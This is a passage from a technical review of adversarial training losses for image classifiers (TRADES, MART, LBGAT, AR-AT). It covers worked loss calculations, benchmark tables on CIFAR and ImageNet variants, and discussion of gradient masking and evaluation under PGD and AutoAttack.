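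Finally, the bound contains the true maximum over all allowed perturbations, whereas training uses the best perturbation found in a few gradient steps, so the computed penalty never exceeds the true one. The network can reduce the computed penalty by making its predictions stable around x or by making x hard to attack by gradient descent, which is called gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues expected a more thorough search for perturbations to produce better defences.

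### The loss on a single image

Suppose a three-class network gives a clean image the probabilities (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), with the true class first, and an attack changes them to (0.50, 0.40, 0.10). The cross-entropy on the clean image is −ln 0.80, or 0.223. The KL divergence is

$$0.80\ln\frac{0.80}{0.50} + 0.15\ln\frac{0.15}{0.40} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.10} = 0.376 - 0.147 - 0.035 = 0.194.$$

With β = 6, the loss is 0.223 + 6 × 0.194 = 1.39. The penalty makes up about 84% of it, even though the network still classifies the perturbed image correctly and the image adds nothing to the boundary error. Classic adversarial training would use only the cross-entropy on the perturbed image, which is −ln 0.50, or 0.69.

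For this image, the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the logits of the perturbed copy is p(x') − p(x), which is (−0.30, 0.25, 0.05). Gradient descent therefore raises the correct logit and lowers the other two until the predictions match. The cross-entropy of classic training would have the gradient (−0.50, 0.40, 0.10) at the same point, and training would keep increasing the probability of the correct class until it reached 1.

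The penalty contains p(x), so it also changes the clean prediction. On the correct logit of the clean image, the cross-entropy has a gradient of −0.20, which raises the logit. The KL divergence has a gradient of +0.22, which lowers it, and β = 6 scales this to +1.32. The net update therefore makes the network less confident about the clean image, as it would in this example for any β above about 0.91. Both images pass through the same weights, so this calculation only approximates the real effect. Still, it gives one reason why a strong penalty reduces clean accuracy, since the penalty pulls the clean prediction toward the adversarial one as well as the reverse.

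The penalty reaches zero only if the network gives the same probabilities everywhere within the budget. A large β therefore flattens the predictions around each training image. A decision boundary can only run where the two highest probabilities are equal, so a flat region around a confident prediction keeps the boundary outside the budget. Flat predictions can still be inaccurate, though. A CIFAR-10 network that gave every class a probability of 0.1 on every image would have no penalty. The clean term rules this out, because such a network has a cross-entropy of 2.30 on each image.

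### The training algorithm

Zhang and colleagues alternate between attacking a batch of images and updating the weights. For CIFAR-10 they set ε to 0.031. One round works as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 images with their labels.
2. Copy each image and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the copy.
3. From there, take ten PGD steps of size 0.007 that raise the penalty instead of the cross-entropy.
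4. Compute the full loss from the clean images, the copies and the labels, and take one gradient step on the weights.

The TRADES attack searches for the image whose prediction differs most from the prediction on the clean image. It never uses the label, whereas the attack in classic adversarial training searches for the image on which the network does worst at predicting the label.

The noise in step 2 is only about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, but the attack fails without it. If the copy started exactly at x, the two predictions would be identical, so the KL divergence would be at its minimum of zero. Its gradient, p(x') − p(x), would also be zero, and so would the sign of every entry. The copy would still equal x after ten steps, and the method would reduce to ordinary training.

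A small offset is enough because PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient. The first step moves each pixel value by the full 0.007 however small the gradient is near x, though its direction depends partly on the noise. Classic adversarial training doesn't need an offset. In the example above, the gradient of the cross-entropy at the clean image is (−0.20, 0.15, 0.05), so an attack can start there.

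Ten steps of 0.007 add up to 0.07, so a pixel value can cross the whole allowed range of 0.062. The steps add ten gradient computations to every weight update. Zhang and colleagues say adversarial training in general takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

Results with an older loss by Zheng and colleagues show how much the attack matters. This loss also penalises changes in the prediction, but it perturbs the images only with random Gaussian noise. When Zhang and colleagues used it to train a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, the network reached 94.64% clean accuracy and 0.15% robust accuracy under PGD. Predictions that are stable under random noise can still be very unstable in the few directions an attacker would choose.

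### Adversarial logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed a method that was closer to TRADES and used a real attack, but still failed. The loss was cross-entropy on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, plus λ times the squared distance between the logits of each clean image and those of its adversarial copy. Kannan et al. argued that adversarial training teaches the network to give both images the same label, but not that they are more alike than any other two images of that class.

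The extra term brought modest gains on small datasets. Accuracy under PGD rose from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN. The gain was much larger on ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 3.9% to 27.9% under targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255 and at most ten steps. In a targeted attack, the attacker has to make the network output one particular wrong class.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the models released with the published code. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen class 98.6% of the time. Under untargeted attacks, where any wrong class will do, accuracy was 0.1%. Plots of the loss around test images showed a bumpier surface than that of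 a normally trained network, so PGD needed more steps but still succeeded. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for those models but replied that their reported figures came from other, unreleased models. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach and colleagues, 2018) extended the criticism to logit pairing methods in general.

TRADES has a similar structure to logit pairing, so it matters why logit pairing failed. Engstrom and colleagues note that logit pairing differs from the min-max objective of classic adversarial training in two ways. Its loss includes clean images, and its training attack aims for a particular wrong class instead of the highest loss. The clean images are probably not the cause, since TRADES computes its only label-based term on clean images and has held up under much stronger attacks.

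Zhang and colleagues instead emphasize that their penalty is a calibrated loss and the squared distance isn't. Distances between logits can mislead. For example, the logits (2, 1, 0) and (5, 4, 3) produce identical probabilities, so their KL divergence is zero, but their squared distance is 27. However, the KL penalty doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions either, so calibration is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The weaker attack during training seems the most likely cause, although neither paper tested the possible causes separately.

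### How β shifts the balance

Zhang and colleagues tested how β affects clean and robust accuracy by training a ResNet-18, a smaller network than the WideResNets, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β between 0.1 and 5. They measured robust accuracy with twenty-step PGD.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Boundary error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% |
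| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 32.65% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

Robust accuracy rises by less and less for each point of clean accuracy lost. Going from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 6.0. The last step, from 4 to 5, lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raises robust accuracy by only 0.4. The boundary error keeps falling, but by the end most of the fall comes from images that the network no longer classifies correctly even without an attack.

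On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, increasing β over the same range raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because MNIST is an easier task. They describe the method as not very sensitive to β, which fits the MNIST results better than the CIFAR-10 results, and recommend values from 1 to 10. They used 1 and 6 in their main experiments, and 6 has become the usual setting.

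More recent results show the same trade-off. In *ExGrad* (2026), raising β from 3 to 9 on a WideResNet-28-4 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.94% to 82.40% and raised robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 50.23% to 53.12%. Robust accuracy rose by a little over one point for each point of clean accuracy lost. The best β can also change with the amount of training data, as it does for models trained on synthetic images.

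### Results against classic adversarial training

For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues used WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and attacked every model with twenty-step PGD at ε = 0.031. The comparison includes a loss by Kurakin and colleagues that adds the cross-entropy on adversarial images to the cross-entropy on clean ones.

| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
| --- | --- | --- |
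| Classic (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| Clean plus adversarial cross-entropy (Kurakin and colleagues) | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

With β = 1, TRADES beat the classic model on both clean and robust accuracy. With β = 6, its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower than the classic model's and its robust accuracy was 9.6 points higher. The comparison with the loss of Kurakin and colleagues is better evidence of the penalty's effect, because Zhang and colleagues trained both models with the same architecture, batch size, learning rate, and number and size of attack steps. Both losses have a clean term, but the Kurakin loss also trains the network to predict the label on the adversarial image, while TRADES trains it to match its own prediction on the clean image. At almost equal clean accuracy, TRADES had 10.7 points more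 robust accuracy. On MNIST, TRADES had no real advantage over classic training, with 96.07% against 96.01%.

TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which used Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. The organisers attacked each model with the five best entries from a separate attack track and scored it by the average ℓ2 size of the smallest perturbation that fooled it. The TRADES entry came first out of 1,995, and its average perturbation was 11.41% larger than the runner-up's. Because attackers could see only the predicted label, not the gradients or scores, a model couldn't win through gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker.

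Later work showed that much of TRADES's advantage over classic adversarial training on CIFAR-10 came from training details other than the loss. Classic adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which training past a certain point makes the network more robust on training images but less robust on test images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust error under ten-step PGD fell to a low of 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

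TRADES overfits in the same way, but the original code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76, just before overfitting sets in. When Rice and colleagues trained it for longer, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. They concluded that classic adversarial training with early stopping does as well as TRADES, for which the original paper reported a robust error of 43.4%. They chose the best checkpoint using the test set, which makes both methods' robust errors look slightly lower than they should.

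Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared further settings. One is weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update. Another is the mode of batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the signals inside the network. While the attack runs, it can use statistics from the current batch ("train") or stored averages ("eval"). They retrained both methods on WideResNet-34-10 with matching settings at ε = 8/255 and tested them with AutoAttack:

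| Weight decay | Normalisation mode | Classic: clean / robust | TRADES: clean / robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0002 | train | 86.14% / 48.72% | 84.50% / 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | train | 86.07% / 52.19% | 84.04% / 53.83% |
| 0.0005 | eval | 87.38% / 51.93% | 85.48% / 53.80% |

With equal settings, TRADES is about two points more robust than classic training and about two points less accurate on clean images. The two released models on RobustBench differ by nine points of robust accuracy, so most of that gap can't be due to the loss. Changing only the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 raised the robust accuracy of classic training by 3.5 points, more than switching to TRADES did in any row.

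These results also help explain why Rice and colleagues found no difference. In the middle row, TRADES leads by 1.64 points under AutoAttack but only 0.81 under ten-step PGD, so a comparison using PGD alone shows only about half of an already small advantage. Pang and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold on other datasets.

On CIFAR-10 at least, a fair test of any later loss needs the same weight decay, stopping rule and normalisation mode for every competitor.

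### From PGD to AutoAttack

The original model's robust accuracy of 56.61% under 20-step PGD was also somewhat too high. Zhang, Yu and colleagues published the weights with their code and invited others to attack the model. Running PGD for 1,000 steps lowered robust accuracy only to 56.43%, but AutoAttack lowered it to 53.08%. The strongest attack on their list, from December 2020, lowered it to 52.92%.

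*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) breaks down the drop in accuracy by the loss that the attacker maximises. A 100-step attack on the cross-entropy left the model with 55.21% accuracy. The same number of steps on the margin between the correct logit and the largest other logit left 53.94%. A loss designed to limit rounding errors in the gradient left 53.27%, close to AutoAttack's result with about a fiftieth of the steps. Attacks on the cross-entropy therefore miss perturbations that attacks on other losses find, but only for a few images in a hundred.

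A drop of 3.5 points is ordinary for an adversarially trained network. The classic models of Pang and colleagues lost about four points between ten-step PGD and AutoAttack. People have also attacked the released TRADES model for years, and its robust accuracy has settled close to 53%.

### Runs that only look robust

Not every TRADES run ends so well. According to *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), training sometimes produces a network whose accuracy under PGD is far above its accuracy under AutoAttack. The study calls the effect probabilistic: it strikes some runs and spares others, and the choice of settings changes the odds. Four conditions make it more likely:

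- a small batch size
- a low β, with β = 1 among the worst values
- a high learning rate
- a harder task with more classes, such as CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10

The study traces the problem to gradient masking, partly with a score called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). The score indicates whether an attack has finished its work. If g is the gradient of the attacker's loss at the perturbed image x', the score for an ℓ∞ budget is

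$$c(x') = \epsilon \lVert g \rVert_1 - \langle x' - x,\; g \rangle.$$

This score uses the gradient to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the budget. If a pixel value has a positive gradient and the attack has already pushed it to the upper limit, the two terms cancel and the pixel value adds nothing to the score. If the attack has left it at the lower limit, it adds 2ε times the gradient. A score near zero means that PGD has found a maximum, judging by the gradient alone. A high score means that PGD has stopped where the loss still slopes steeply, which happens when the surface is so rough that the gradient before each step doesn't predict the loss after it.

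The unstable runs had high scores. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, found adversarial examples that PGD had missed. This is a known symptom of gradient masking, so it supported that diagnosis.

The failure resembles that of adversarial logit pairing. In both cases the network can lower its penalty by making the training attack fail, without making its predictions stable. A low β may be risky because a light penalty lets the network fit the clean labels with steep, irregular outputs, as long as ten steps of PGD can't exploit them. This explanation doesn't cover why small batches or extra classes matter, and the study reports only observed associations for those settings.

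In some unstable runs, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack closed again without intervention after a number of epochs. This suggested a remedy in which the trainer monitors the FOSC score and adds Gaussian noise to the input images whenever the score exceeds a threshold. Runs that stay below the threshold are unaffected. Simpler options are to choose safer settings or to discard the run and start again. Adversarial weight perturbation, a popular addition that perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training, did not solve the problem.

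Checkpoint selection makes the effect more harmful. Pang and colleagues, like many others, kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD. In an unstable run, that rule favours the epochs in which masking inflates that accuracy. Testing the chosen model with AutoAttack reveals the error but doesn't recover a better checkpoint.

Single-step training has a related failure called catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* describes robust accuracy under PGD collapsing to almost zero within a few epochs while accuracy under the single-step attack rises sharply. PGD is therefore enough to reveal this failure, whereas in the unstable TRADES runs PGD is the attack that fails. Most single-step methods also can't recover from catastrophic overfitting, while the unstable TRADES runs can recover.

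No other group appears to have repeated the 2024 study, so it is uncertain how often the problem occurs outside its settings. Earlier results suggest that TRADES is stable in a different sense. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021), Dong and colleagues gave the training images random labels. Classic adversarial training failed to converge, which they linked to unstable gradients, whereas TRADES learned the labels. That experiment tested whether training makes progress, which it can do steadily even when it is heading towards a network with masked gradients.

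The question matters in practice because low values of β are still used. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large comparison of ways to fine-tune pretrained models, fixes β at 1 on the grounds that tuning it would give TRADES an unfair advantage over classic adversarial training, which has no such weight. In the ResNet-18 sweep, β = 1 was six points less robust than β = 5, and in the 2024 study it was among the settings most prone to masking.

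## Changing the prediction that the penalty matches (MART, LBGAT, AR-AT)

TRADES penalizes a network when its prediction for a perturbed image differs from its current prediction for the clean image. The clean prediction is the target, and when it is wrong, the penalty trains the network to repeat the mistake on perturbed images. The penalty can also change the target, because it affects the clean prediction as well as the adversarial one. MART addresses the first problem by using the true label in the adversarial part of the loss. LBGAT addresses the second by taking the target from another network, and AR-AT does so by preventing the penalty from changing the target.

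### When the clean prediction is wrong

Li, Wang and Xin (2020), in *An Integrated Approach to Produce Robust Deep Neural Network Models*, pointed out that the TRADES penalty pushes the decision boundary away from an image even when the image is on the wrong side. The clean cross-entropy has to move the boundary across that image, so the two terms can conflict.

Suppose a three-class network gives a clean image the probabilities (0.20, 0.70, 0.10), with the true class first. One perturbation within the budget worsens the prediction to (0.10, 0.80, 0.10), and another corrects it to (0.55, 0.35, 0.10). The KL divergence from the clean prediction is 0.05 for the first perturbation and 0.28 for the second. The TRADES attack searches for the largest divergence without using the label, so of these two it selects the perturbation that corrects the mistake. The gradient of the penalty with respect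 to the perturbed image's logits is then (0.35, −0.35, 0), and gradient descent lowers the correct logit on an input that the network had classified correctly. The penalty also pulls the clean prediction towards the perturbed one, which is correct here, so the network may still end up with the right answer even though part of the training signal opposes the label.

Li and colleagues replaced the penalty with β times the cross-entropy between the adversarial prediction and the true label. They compared this loss with TRADES on CIFAR-10, using a 20-layer residual network that has about 270,000 weights and adds Gaussian noise inside every block. With β = 8, TRADES reached 75.82% clean accuracy and 46.95% accuracy under a 20-step iterative FGSM attack at ε = 0.031. The label-based loss reached 79.31% and 48.02%.

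That result conflicts with the comparison in the original TRADES paper, where a very similar loss trailed TRADES by more than ten points of robust accuracy on a WideResNet-34-10. Li and colleagues used a much smaller network, which may explain some of the difference. They also injected noise, which makes gradient attacks less reliable, and did not use AutoAttack. Their reasoning is sound, but their experiment is weak evidence that dropping the penalty is the right way to address the objection.

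### MART

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, kept the penalty but made it depend on how well the network classifies the clean image. They began by observing that an adversarial example is properly defined only for an image that the network already classifies correctly. Classic adversarial training perturbs every image, including the misclassified ones.

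To test whether this matters, they took a CIFAR-10 network trained with classic adversarial training and selected the training images it misclassified, along with an equal number it classified correctly. They retrained the network several times, treating one set differently each time, and measured robust accuracy with twenty-step PGD at ε = 8/255. Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed reduced robustness sharply, whereas leaving the correctly classified ones unperturbed had only a slight effect. Using a weaker attack on the misclassified images made almost no difference, but adding a KL penalty to their loss clearly improved robustness. So the loss on misclassified images seemed to matter much more than the strength of the attack on them.

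The MART loss follows from this. With β for the weight of the penalty, it is

$$\text{BCE}\big(p(x'), y\big) + \beta\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\, D_{KL}\big(p(x) \parallel p(x')\big),$$

where BCE stands for boosted cross-entropy:

$$\text{BCE}\big(p(x'), y\big) = -\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x')\Big).$$

The first part of the boosted cross-entropy is the standard adversarial training loss. The second part is large when a wrong class has a high probability, so minimizing it lowers the probability of the most likely wrong class and widens the margin. Unlike TRADES, MART has no cross-entropy term on the clean image and uses that image only in the penalty.

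The factor 1 − p_y(x) is a smooth version of a yes-or-no test for whether the network misclassifies the clean image. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.80, the factor is 0.20. For the misclassified image above, it is 0.80. *Advancing Example Exploitation* (2023) also describes this factor as large for easily misclassified examples. Since the factor never exceeds 1, MART applies a smaller KL penalty than TRADES to every image at the same β, but the reduction is 80% for the correctly classified image and 20% for the misclassified one.

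MART therefore keeps most of the penalty where Li and colleagues objected to it, but it also trains the adversarial prediction toward the label. MART's attack raises the cross-entropy, so for the misclassified image it would choose the perturbation that gives (0.10, 0.80, 0.10). The boosted cross-entropy there has a gradient of −1.30 on the correct logit, so gradient descent raises that logit. The penalty helps raise it as long as the perturbed prediction is worse than the clean one, and opposes the increase only once the perturbed prediction becomes better.

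*The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion about these images, calling the alignment between misclassified examples unnecessary or even harmful. It instead matches against an inverse adversarial example, a copy of the image perturbed to lower the loss rather than raise it. The prediction on this copy is more likely to be correct than the prediction on the clean image.

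MART's results look less impressive under AutoAttack than under PGD. Its released WideResNet-28-10, trained on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra unlabelled images, has 87.50% clean and 56.29% robust accuracy on RobustBench at ℓ∞ 8/255. A model of the same architecture by Carmon and colleagues, trained with the TRADES loss and extra unlabelled images, has 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues had found MART more robust than Carmon and colleagues' method under twenty-step PGD.

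Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, retrained classic adversarial training, TRADES and MART without extra data. These are their clean and AutoAttack accuracies at 8/255:

| Network and data | Classic | TRADES | MART |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.77% / 42.42% | 81.25% / 48.54% | 82.15% / 47.83% |
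| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 86.06% / 46.26% | 84.33% / 51.75% | 86.10% / 49.11% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 55.82% / 19.50% | 54.74% / 23.60% | 54.54% / 26.04% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 59.83% / 23.94% | 57.61% / 26.88% | 57.75% / 24.89% |

MART is more robust than TRADES in only one of the four rows, the one for Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes with 9,469 training images of 160 by 160 pixels. There it had 84.07% clean and 59.89% robust accuracy, against 79.21% and 53.98% for TRADES. On CIFAR-10, MART is more robust than classic training but less robust than TRADES, with somewhat better clean accuracy than TRADES. Each loss ran with its published default settings, not matched ones, and for these three methods the table gives single results with no measure of variation. On the CIFAR datasets, MART's advantage over TRADES doesn't seem to hold reliably under a strong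 attack. The Imagenette result suggests that the data matter, although it's a single comparison.

### LBGAT: a target from a second network

The other complaint about TRADES is that its penalty drags the clean prediction towards the adversarial one, even when the clean prediction is correct.

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, avoided this by training two networks together. The natural network g sees only clean images, and the robust network f sees only adversarial ones. With f and g standing for the logits, the loss is

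$$\text{MSE}\big(f(x'),\, g(x)\big) + \text{CE}\big(\text{softmax}(g(x)),\, y\big),$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference. In each round, PGD uses the label to find adversarial images for the robust network. The natural network then processes the clean images and the robust network the adversarial ones, and one gradient step updates both. After training, the natural network is no longer needed.

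The robust network learns to match the logits that the natural network gives the clean image, instead of learning from labels directly. These logits carry more information than a label does. Cui and colleagues give the example of a dog that looks a little like a cat. A normally trained network may give "cat" a probability of 0.5, an understandable mistake, but an attacker can make an adversarially trained network predict "truck". Matching the natural network's logits teaches the robust network which classes resemble each other.

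Cui and colleagues argue that a network trained only on adversarial images should also do well on clean ones. They reason that the clean image lies at the centre of the region the attacker searches, and that the loss there should be lower than at the worst point. If the network's output at the worst point is close to the target, its output at the clean image should be closer still.

The ablations used a WideResNet-34-10 as the robust network and a ResNet-18 as the natural one. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, the loss above gave 88.22% clean accuracy and 57.55% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Adding a cross-entropy term for the robust network lowered robust accuracy to 55.50% and barely changed clean accuracy. Replacing the squared difference with a KL divergence gave 88.00% clean and 56.10% robust accuracy.

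Adversarial logit pairing used the same squared distance as LBGAT and failed. LBGAT remains robust under AutoAttack, so the distance alone can't have caused that failure. This makes it more likely that logit pairing failed because its training attack was weak.

Cui and colleagues also tried training the natural network in advance and keeping it fixed. With a fixed ensemble of two large networks as the target, a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100 reached 67.72% clean accuracy and 30.20% under twenty-step PGD at ε = 0.031. Using a ResNet-18 as the natural network and training it jointly with the WideResNet gave 66.29% and 34.30%. In joint training, the matching term also updates the natural network, which can settle on logits that the robust network can reproduce. The two versions used different natural networks, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of joint training, but the four-point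 gain in PGD accuracy with a smaller natural network suggests that joint training helps.

The main comparison used the same architecture (WideResNet-34-10), weight decay, batch size and training attack as the original TRADES experiments. The β column gives the weight of an optional TRADES penalty added to LBGAT. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.031.

| Loss | β | CIFAR-10: clean / robust | CIFAR-100: clean / robust |
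| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRADES | 6 | 84.92% / 52.64% | 56.50% / 26.87% |
| LBGAT | 0 | 88.22% / 52.86% | 70.03% / 27.05% |
| LBGAT | 6 | 81.98% / 53.14% | 60.43% / 29.34% |

With β = 0, LBGAT has 3.3 points more clean accuracy than TRADES on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 points more on CIFAR-100, with nearly the same robust accuracy. The leaderboard's own evaluation puts the CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy 0.2 points below that of TRADES instead of 0.2 above, so there is no meaningful gain in robustness. Adding the TRADES penalty back raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 2.3 points but lowers clean accuracy by 9.6. On CIFAR-10, it lowers clean accuracy by 6.2 points with almost no gain in robust accuracy.

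LBGAT's gain in clean accuracy seems reliable. In five runs by Waseda and colleagues on CIFAR-100 with the same architecture, LBGAT averaged 68.17% clean accuracy and 26.92% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 57.61% and 26.88% for TRADES. The larger benefit on CIFAR-100 fits the idea that similarities between classes matter, because that dataset has many more similar classes.

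Better training settings for TRADES close part of its gap with LBGAT on CIFAR-10. LBGAT is 2.7 points more accurate on clean images than Pang and colleagues' TRADES model, which was trained with a weight decay of 0.0005 and normalisation in eval mode, but about a point less robust under AutoAttack. The TRADES model was tested at a slightly larger budget, 8/255, but LBGAT might well benefit from the same training settings. LBGAT also transferred poorly to Imagenette. Waseda and colleagues had to cut its learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 to stop the gradients exploding, and it reached 80.80% clean and 50.42% robust accuracy, which made it less robust than both TRADES and classic training.

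### Gradient conflict and AR-AT

LBGAT needs a second network during training. When Cui and colleagues made the two networks share convolution weights on CIFAR-100, keeping only batch normalisation separate, clean accuracy fell from 70.03% to 64.89% and AutoAttack accuracy from 27.05% to 24.02%. Waseda and colleagues looked for a way to make one network do the work of both, and began by asking why the penalty harms classification.

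Their answer is gradient conflict. Two losses conflict when the dot product of their gradients with respect to the weights is negative, so that a small step that lowers one raises the other. To study this, they used a simple loss with three terms: cross-entropy on the adversarial image, cross-entropy on the clean image, and a distance between the network's internal representations of the two. Call these representations z' and z. For a symmetric distance,

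$$\text{Dist}(z', z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{Dist}(z', \text{sg}(z)) + \text{Dist}(\text{sg}(z'), z)\big],$$

where sg, for stop-gradient, means that training treats the quantity as a constant. The first term moves the adversarial representation towards the clean one. The second moves the clean representation towards the adversarial one. In a single linear layer with weights W, the adversarial representation equals the clean one plus Wᵀδ, where δ is the perturbation. The first term therefore trains the layer to suppress Wᵀδ. The second asks the clean representation to imitate a disturbance that it has no way of predicting.

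Waseda and colleagues saw strong gradient conflict when they minimised only the second term, and most of it disappeared when they minimised only the first. With both terms, the cosine similarity between the gradients of the penalty and the classification losses stayed close to zero, and about half of the parameters in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had conflicting gradients at every batch size they tried. Two unrelated gradients would also have a similarity near zero and conflict on about half of the parameters, so the test of the separate terms is better evidence that one direction of the penalty causes the conflict. They also measured a negative similarity in many layers of a network trained with TRADES.

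AR-AT, short for asymmetric representation-regularized adversarial training, keeps only the first term:

$$a\,\text{CE}\big(p(x'), y\big) + b\,\text{CE}\big(\tilde p(x), y\big) + \beta\,\text{Dist}\big(h(z'), \text{sg}(\tilde z)\big).$$

The distance is cosine distance, and h is a small two-layer network that predicts the clean representation from the adversarial one and smooths the updates. Each epoch, a equals the previous epoch's clean training accuracy and b equals 1 − a, so the emphasis shifts to adversarial images as the network learns the clean ones. The weight β is 30 for a ResNet-18 and 100 for a WideResNet-34-10. These values aren't comparable with the value of 6 used in TRADES, because the distance is on a different scale.

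The tildes mark quantities computed with a separate set of batch normalisation layers. Clean and adversarial images produce different batch statistics, so shared normalisation layers learn an average that suits neither. AR-AT passes the two kinds of image through separate normalisation layers and shares all other weights. Some earlier methods did the same, but choosing the layers at test time required knowing whether an image was adversarial. AR-AT avoids this by always using the adversarial layers at test time.

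The choice of normalisation layers has a large effect. A ResNet-18 trained with AR-AT on CIFAR-10 had 87.93% clean accuracy and 52.13% accuracy under twenty-step PGD at 8/255. When Waseda and colleagues switched the same network to its clean normalisation layers, clean accuracy rose to 92.84% and accuracy under attack fell to 1.98%.

They also added the stop-gradient and the separate normalisation one at a time. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without the small predictor network:

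| Stop-gradient | Separate normalisation | Clean | Robust | Gradient similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | 82.93% | 46.50% | 0.06 |
| yes | no | 82.47% | 45.21% | 0.68 |
| no | yes | 84.35% | 47.96% | 0.14 |
| yes | yes | 85.51% | 49.30% | 0.59 |

Removing the conflict didn't help by itself. The stop-gradient raised the gradient similarity from 0.06 to 0.68, but clean and robust accuracy both fell. Separate normalisation improved both and hardly changed the similarity. Waseda and colleagues explain that the stop-gradient also weakens the penalty, which lets clean and adversarial representations drift apart and makes sharing normalisation layers more harmful. Once the layers were separate, the stop-gradient added between 1.1 and 5.2 points of clean accuracy across the two architectures and two CIFAR datasets, while robust accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +1.3 points.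 The conflict is therefore only part of the problem, and resolving it mainly improves clean accuracy.

Similar representations of clean and adversarial images aren't enough for robustness either. In their measurements with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between the two representations was 0.9985 with the simple loss, 0.9693 with TRADES and 0.9450 with AR-AT, yet AR-AT was the most robust of the three under AutoAttack.

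The same changes work on TRADES itself. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, an asymmetric version raised clean accuracy from 81.25% to 85.62%, while AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 was almost unchanged (48.54% for the original and 48.58% for the asymmetric version). The gain depends on both changes, since clean accuracy was only 82.13% without the stop-gradient and 80.90% without separate normalisation. The asymmetric version also adds a cross-entropy term on adversarial images and reverses the order of the KL divergence, so the comparison with the original doesn't isolate the effect of asymmetry. Its results were very close to those of LBGAT, which had 85.50% clean accuracy and 49.26% AutoAttack accuracy. Waseda and colleagues take this as a sign that LBGAT works for the same reasons, since its second network has its own normalisation layers and keeps the penalty's gradient on the clean prediction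 out of the robust network's weights.

### How much of AR-AT's gain survives

The full comparison again shows clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255. The last row adds stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages the weights from several points in training.

| Loss | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
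| TRADES | 81.25% / 48.54% | 84.33% / 51.75% | 54.74% / 23.60% | 57.61% / 26.88% |
| LBGAT | 85.00% / 48.85% | 88.19% / 52.56% | 65.87% / 23.19% | 68.17% / 26.92% |
| AR-AT | 87.82% / 49.02% | 90.89% / 50.77% | 67.51% / 23.38% | 72.51% / 24.18% |
| AR-AT with SWA | 86.44% / 50.28% | 90.06% / 54.03% | 67.17% / 24.36% | 72.37% / 27.31% |

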